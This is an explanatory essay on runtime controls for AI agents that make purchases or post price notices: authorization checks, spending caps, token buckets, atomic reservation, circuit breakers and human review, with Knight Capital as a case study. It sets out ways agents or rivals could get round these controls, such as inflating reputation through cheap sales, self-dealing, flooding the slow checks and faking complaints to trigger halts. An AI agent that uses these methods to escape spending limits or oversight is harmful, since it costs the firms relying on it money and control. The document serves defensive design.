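No rating can guarantee that an agent will behave, so a relying party also needs limits that protect it when the rating is wrong. Software can apply these limits and check identity, permission and past conduct in one procedure before every action. The firm's payment software runs this procedure for a purchase and looks up the seller's record, while the feed's software runs it for a price notice and looks up the record of the firm's agent.

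```
decide(request):
    if a halt is in force                                  -> refuse
    if a signature or credential fails                     -> refuse
    if the permission doesn't cover the request            -> refuse
    if the action is hard to undo and evidence is thin     -> hold for a person
    limit = the most that the track record and tests support
    grant = reserve(the smaller of limit and amount requested)
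    if grant is zero                                       -> refuse
    if grant is less than the amount requested             -> allow with a lower limit
    otherwise                                              -> allow

after the action:
    settle the reservation
    record the outcome
```

The reserve step sets the money aside before the agent acts. If the budget can't cover the whole amount, the step sets aside whatever is left.

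| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a 12-dollar copper price from a seller with a long, good record | Allow | Every check passes |
| Prepay a new seller 20 dollars for 200 prices | Allow with a lower limit | The evidence supports only 5 dollars, which buys 50 prices |
| Post that a large copper mine has closed | Hold for a person | Traders would act on it at once, and the agent has only ever posted prices |
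| Buy a 12-dollar copper price after the firm has halted the agent | Refuse | A halt overrides every other check |

If a person approves a held request, the software should repeat the whole procedure, because the permission may have expired or the budget may have run out in the meantime.

### How long the checks take

A simple check on a nearby machine can take almost no time. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that decided on each tool call in 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a cloud service, excluding network time. Its local version took 174 milliseconds because it ran a separate Python process. Other steps can be slower than the decision itself. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts issuing a short-lived credential at tens of milliseconds. None of these figures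 includes looking up a reputation or a test result, so the full procedure would take longer.

A tool call typically takes 200 milliseconds to several seconds, so a 53-millisecond check would add little delay for an agent that makes one call at a time. An agent that makes 50 purchases a second has only 20 milliseconds for each. If the cloud service checked purchases one at a time, it could approve only about 19 a second, so it would have to check about three at once to keep up.

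*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests a fast path for familiar, low-risk requests and a slow path for the rest, with a full evaluation and perhaps human review. Somebody has to define which requests are familiar, and attackers will try to make theirs look familiar. Tomašev and colleagues go further and would let short, predictable, unimportant tasks skip most of the checks, since checking could take more effort than the task is worth.

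### Limits that grow with evidence

Tomašev and colleagues call for graduated authority. Agents with little earned trust would face mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of each transaction, while those with a high reputation would work with little intervention. The proposal doesn't include a formula for how quickly the caps should rise, and a careless formula is easy to exploit.

Suppose a buyer limits each new seller to orders of 1 dollar and doubles the limit after every ten good sales. A seller can raise its limit to 1,024 dollars by honestly completing 100 ten-cent sales, worth 10 dollars in total. It can then accept a 1,024-dollar order and deliver nothing. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a similar trick, in which an agent inflates its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

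The buyer can make this harder by counting only sales close to the current limit. The seller then has to make ten sales at about 1 dollar, ten at about 2 dollars and so on, doubling up to 512 dollars, for a total of about 10,230 dollars. At 50 sales a second, it could still finish in two seconds, so the rule also needs a minimum time at each level. With a minimum of one week per level, the process would take ten weeks for honest newcomers as well as cheats.

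A patient seller can still earn money while its limit rises, then cheat once it reaches the highest limit. A seller that sells to its own spare wallets also gets most of the 10,230 dollars back. A buyer should therefore never let the limit exceed what it can afford to lose plus any deposit it could claim, however good the seller's record.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a fault makes the firm's agent buy worthless data 50 times a second at 20 dollars per purchase. It spends 1,000 dollars a second until something stops it.

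| What stops the agent | Time it keeps buying | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A cap of 2,000 dollars | 2 seconds | 2,000 dollars |
| A revocation that takes 60 seconds to reach sellers | 60 seconds | 60,000 dollars |
| The expiry of a five-minute token | Up to 5 minutes | 300,000 dollars |
| A person who notices after 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 2.7 million dollars |

With the cap in place, the other delays no longer affect how much money the firm can lose. But a daily cap still lets the agent waste a whole day's budget before anyone can react. If the cap resets at midnight, an agent that fails just before then can spend 4,000 dollars in four seconds.

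A token bucket spreads the spending out. The tokens in this case are just a count of what the agent may still spend. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and refills at a steady rate *r*. Each action uses some up, and an action that needs more than the bucket holds has to wait. In any period of length *t*, the agent can use at most

*b* + *r* × *t*

Suppose the bucket holds 100 dollars and refills at 2,000 dollars a day, or about 83 dollars an hour. The faulty agent empties it in a tenth of a second and can then make one 20-dollar purchase about every 14 minutes. If the firm notices after an hour, it has lost at most 183 dollars. But an honest agent that suddenly needs 300 dollars' worth of data has to wait almost two and a half hours for the last of it.

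A bucket also improves on the feed's limit of 100 notices an hour. If the feed restarts its count on the hour, an agent can post 100 notices at 10:59 and another 100 at 11:00. With a bucket that holds ten notices and gains one every 36 seconds, the agent can post at most 13 in those two minutes.

### Checking and spending in one step

All of these limits can fail when requests arrive together, for example when the firm has 100 dollars left and two helpers each ask to spend 80.

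| Step | Helper A | Helper B | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the budget: 80 fits | | 0 |
| 2 | | Checks the budget: 80 fits | 0 |
| 3 | Pays 80 | | 80 |
| 4 | | Pays 80 | 160 |

Each check was correct when it happened, but neither included the other helper's planned purchase. Atomic reservation prevents this by combining the check and the deduction in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Helper A reserves 80 dollars, which leaves 20, so helper B can have 20 or nothing. If A's purchase costs only 70, the other 10 dollars go back into the budget.

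Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the fault with three helpers that called a language model at the same time. They shared a budget of 60 units, and each call cost 23. Without a lock, all three read the budget as untouched and went ahead, spending 69 units in each of 30 trials. When each helper had to reserve its 23 units under a lock before calling the model, there was no overspending in 30 trials. The trials were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the fault but can't show how often it occurs in real systems. Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, but these don't show how common the fault is either, because Khan looked for them in projects that had such problems.

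The safe version left much of its budget unused. Nobody knows what a model call will cost until it ends, so each helper had to reserve 31 units. Only one of the three could run, although the budget would have covered two. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. A more precise estimate nearly eliminates the excess but adds roughly one to two seconds per call. A purchase at a quoted price avoids this problem because the cost is known in advance.

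*Global Coherence* (2026) describes two ways to protect a budget that several agents share. A single ledger can check the total whenever an agent spends, or the agents can have separate quotas that add up to the budget. With a ledger, the firm's twenty helpers can hold tokens worth 4,000 dollars in total and still spend no more than 2,000.

Quotas work even when a helper can't reach the ledger, but they can leave money idle. In Khan's experiment, dividing the 60 units equally gave each helper 20, but each had to reserve 31, so none could work. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes reducing this problem by holding back a reserve, typically 10 to 15 percent, and returning unused money to a common pool. Under this scheme, the firm could hold back 200 dollars and give each of the twenty helpers 90.

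Whichever method the firm chooses, it has to carefully code the subtraction of a helper's allowance from its parent's budget. *Concordat* (2026) describes an agent framework that makes this subtraction so that the two agents can't both spend the same money. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent could increase its own budget by assigning one to a helper.

### When a reply never arrives

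A reservation can also go wrong after the payment leaves. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe how. Suppose two helpers have 100 dollars each from a budget of 200:

1. Helper B spends its 100 dollars.
2. Helper A sends a payment of 100 dollars, but the reply gets lost.
3. The firm's software gives up waiting, assumes the payment failed and returns the 100 dollars to the budget.
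4. Helper B spends the returned money.
5. A's original payment goes through, and the firm has spent 300 dollars.

Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved until there is reliable proof that the payment did or didn't happen. If no proof comes, the software writes the money off. A retry must carry the same reference number as the original so the seller's side can recognise it as the same purchase. They tested the design with simulated crashes and small formal models, not in commercial use, and it works only if every payment passes through a gateway that enforces it. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly counts an unclear outcome as the maximum possible cost unless a better measurement turns up.

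A malicious seller can exploit this caution by accepting payment requests and never answering them. Each unanswered request ties up money, and 100 of them at 20 dollars each would freeze the firm's budget for the day. AgentValve has a similar weakness because it reserves trust in the same step as it makes a payment. The firm can limit the damage by capping how much it has outstanding with any one seller.

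### Automatic halts and Knight Capital

Stock markets dealt with runaway software long before AI agents could spend money. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars after a fault in the program that sent its orders to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American markets regulator, describes how a small mistake grew into that loss.

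A technician had copied new code to seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused an old switch, which on that server still activated a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades, leaving Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

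Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these positions accumulated, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so if they grew steadily, an automatic stop would have triggered in under a second. Staff relied instead on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

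Several of Knight's failures have close parallels in an agent's payment system.

| At Knight | In the firm's payment system |
|---|---|
| No automatic control enforced the account's limit | A dashboard displays the daily budget, but the agent can exceed it |
| Some position limits ignored orders still outstanding | The software counts finished purchases but not reserved money |
| No control compared outgoing orders with incoming ones | No control compares purchases with the tasks that required them |
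| Staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading | Staff rewrite the agent's instructions while it keeps buying |

Staff at Knight Capital made the firm's losses worse when they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function on those too. A firm should therefore cut off a faulty agent's access first and look for the cause afterwards.

The SEC already had a rule against this, the market access rule adopted in November 2010. It requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset total. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also requires them to reject apparent duplicates and orders of an unreasonable price or size. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over the financial checks, even when customers trade through its access. By the same principle, a firm that lets another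 company's agent spend its money should enforce the budget itself.

Knight agreed to pay 12 million dollars, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The case shows what can happen when a limit doesn't stop anything, but it is weaker evidence that the rule works, because Knight had been subject to it for a year without complying.

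Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for AI agents. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour, the circuit breaker cancels the agent's active tokens and those further down its delegation chain. The firm could add triggers based on its own records, such as spending at ten times the usual rate or buying the same price repeatedly.

### Why a false post is harder to limit

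A broker can compare its positions with a limit because every trade has a price, and Knight could sell its unwanted shares and find out exactly what the mistake had cost. The harm from a false notice can't be measured in money this way, and a correction doesn't undo it.

The feed can still automate some checks. For example, it could hold any notice whose price differs from the exchange's by more than 5 percent. Knight had a similar control that rejected prices more than 9.5 percent from the best quoted price, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders, and it couldn't catch unwanted orders at ordinary prices. The feed's check would likewise miss a price that is wrong by 2 percent, or a false report that a mine has closed, because that report contains no price.

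For claims like that, the feed has to limit reach instead of money. It could delay a new agent's notices until a second source confirms them, or show them to a few readers first. Both also slow news from honest agents, which is a serious drawback when readers pay for speed.

### When the registry is unreachable or out of date

When the registry is offline, the firm faces the same choice as when a revocation check gets no response, but it can choose differently for different actions. It could keep buying from sellers it checked earlier that day, under a lower spending cap, and refuse new ones. The feed could hold all notices from agents it can't check. An attacker may be able to cause outages, so the lower cap should be an amount the firm is prepared to lose in each one.

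Zhu and Wang show that when agents share a budget, an agent cut off from the others can't tell whether they have already spent it all. It can safely keep spending only if the firm gave it its own share beforehand.

Even when the registry works, looking up every seller before every purchase is slow, so the firm will want to reuse recent scores. The oldest score it should accept depends on how quickly it could lose money to that seller:

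maximum age = acceptable loss / spending per unit of time

If the firm makes 20,000 ten-cent purchases a day, spread evenly over 40 sellers, it spends 50 dollars a day with each. A firm willing to lose 50 dollars to one seller could therefore use day-old scores. At 1,000 dollars a second, it would spend that 50 dollars in a twentieth of a second, and only a cap could limit the loss.

Scores usually change slowly, but a stolen key makes a credential unsafe at once, so the firm should check for revocations far more often than it refreshes scores. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also warns that software must discard a stored decision when the delegation or context behind it changes, even if the decision is only seconds old.

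### When a person should decide

Holding a request for human review makes sense if the reviewer can find out something the software can't, and if waiting would do less harm than a mistake. An editor at the feed can phone the mining company before publishing news of a closure. Nobody at the firm can learn much about a ten-cent price by looking at it, and the price may be out of date by the time they have tried.

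When too many actions are held for human approval, reviewers stop checking them properly. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which reviewers who see constant, often false, alarms start approving requests out of habit and may then be there only to take the blame. Tomašev and colleagues suggest interrupting people only when a case is uncertain or unexpected, and then asking them to explain their decision as well as click. Knight's systems sent 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but staff didn't generally read messages of that type.

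*Concordat* lets a model ask for an approval, but only the designated approver can grant it. This prevents an agent from approving its own request, but it can't make the approver read it. The feed's operators could test reviewers by slipping known false notices into the queue and blocking any they approve. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true catch rate is probably between 36 and 81 percent, which would show that the feed's holds miss many false notices. The feed also needs a rule for unanswered requests. Refusing them after a deadline is safer than approving them automatically, which would reward an attacker for overloading the reviewers.

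### Halts as a weapon

Anyone who can trigger a halt can use it against a competitor. Tomašev and colleagues describe buyers who order real work and then falsely report that it failed. Suppose a circuit breaker cuts off any seller whose score falls below 0.8. Under the beta formula, a seller with 90 good sales out of 100 would drop below that level after 12 false complaints. At ten cents a sale, a rival could shut the seller down for $1.20. If the breaker also cancelled the tokens of the seller's helpers, those helpers would lose their work too.

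How much a trigger can do should therefore depend on how hard it is to fake. Outsiders can't easily fake the firm's own spending records, so those records can justify stopping an agent at once. Complaints from strangers are easy to fake, so they should only lower a seller's limit until someone has checked them. Weighting complaints by the value of the sale would also help, because 12 complaints about ten-cent sales would then hardly affect the limit for a 20-dollar sale.

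An attacker can also clog the procedure without triggering a halt, by provoking a stream of borderline requests that all need the slow, full evaluation. Legitimate requests then have to wait behind them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this a denial-of-authorization attack. Giving each agent its own token bucket for slow checks would contain the attack, unless the attacker can easily register many agents.

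A rival gains much more from falsely triggering a halt of the firm's agent just as copper prices jump than on a quiet afternoon. A halt based only on complaints could therefore end automatically after ten minutes unless a person extends it, and the agent would then restart at a low limit. After a halt based on the firm's own spending, the agent should stay off until someone has found the fault.
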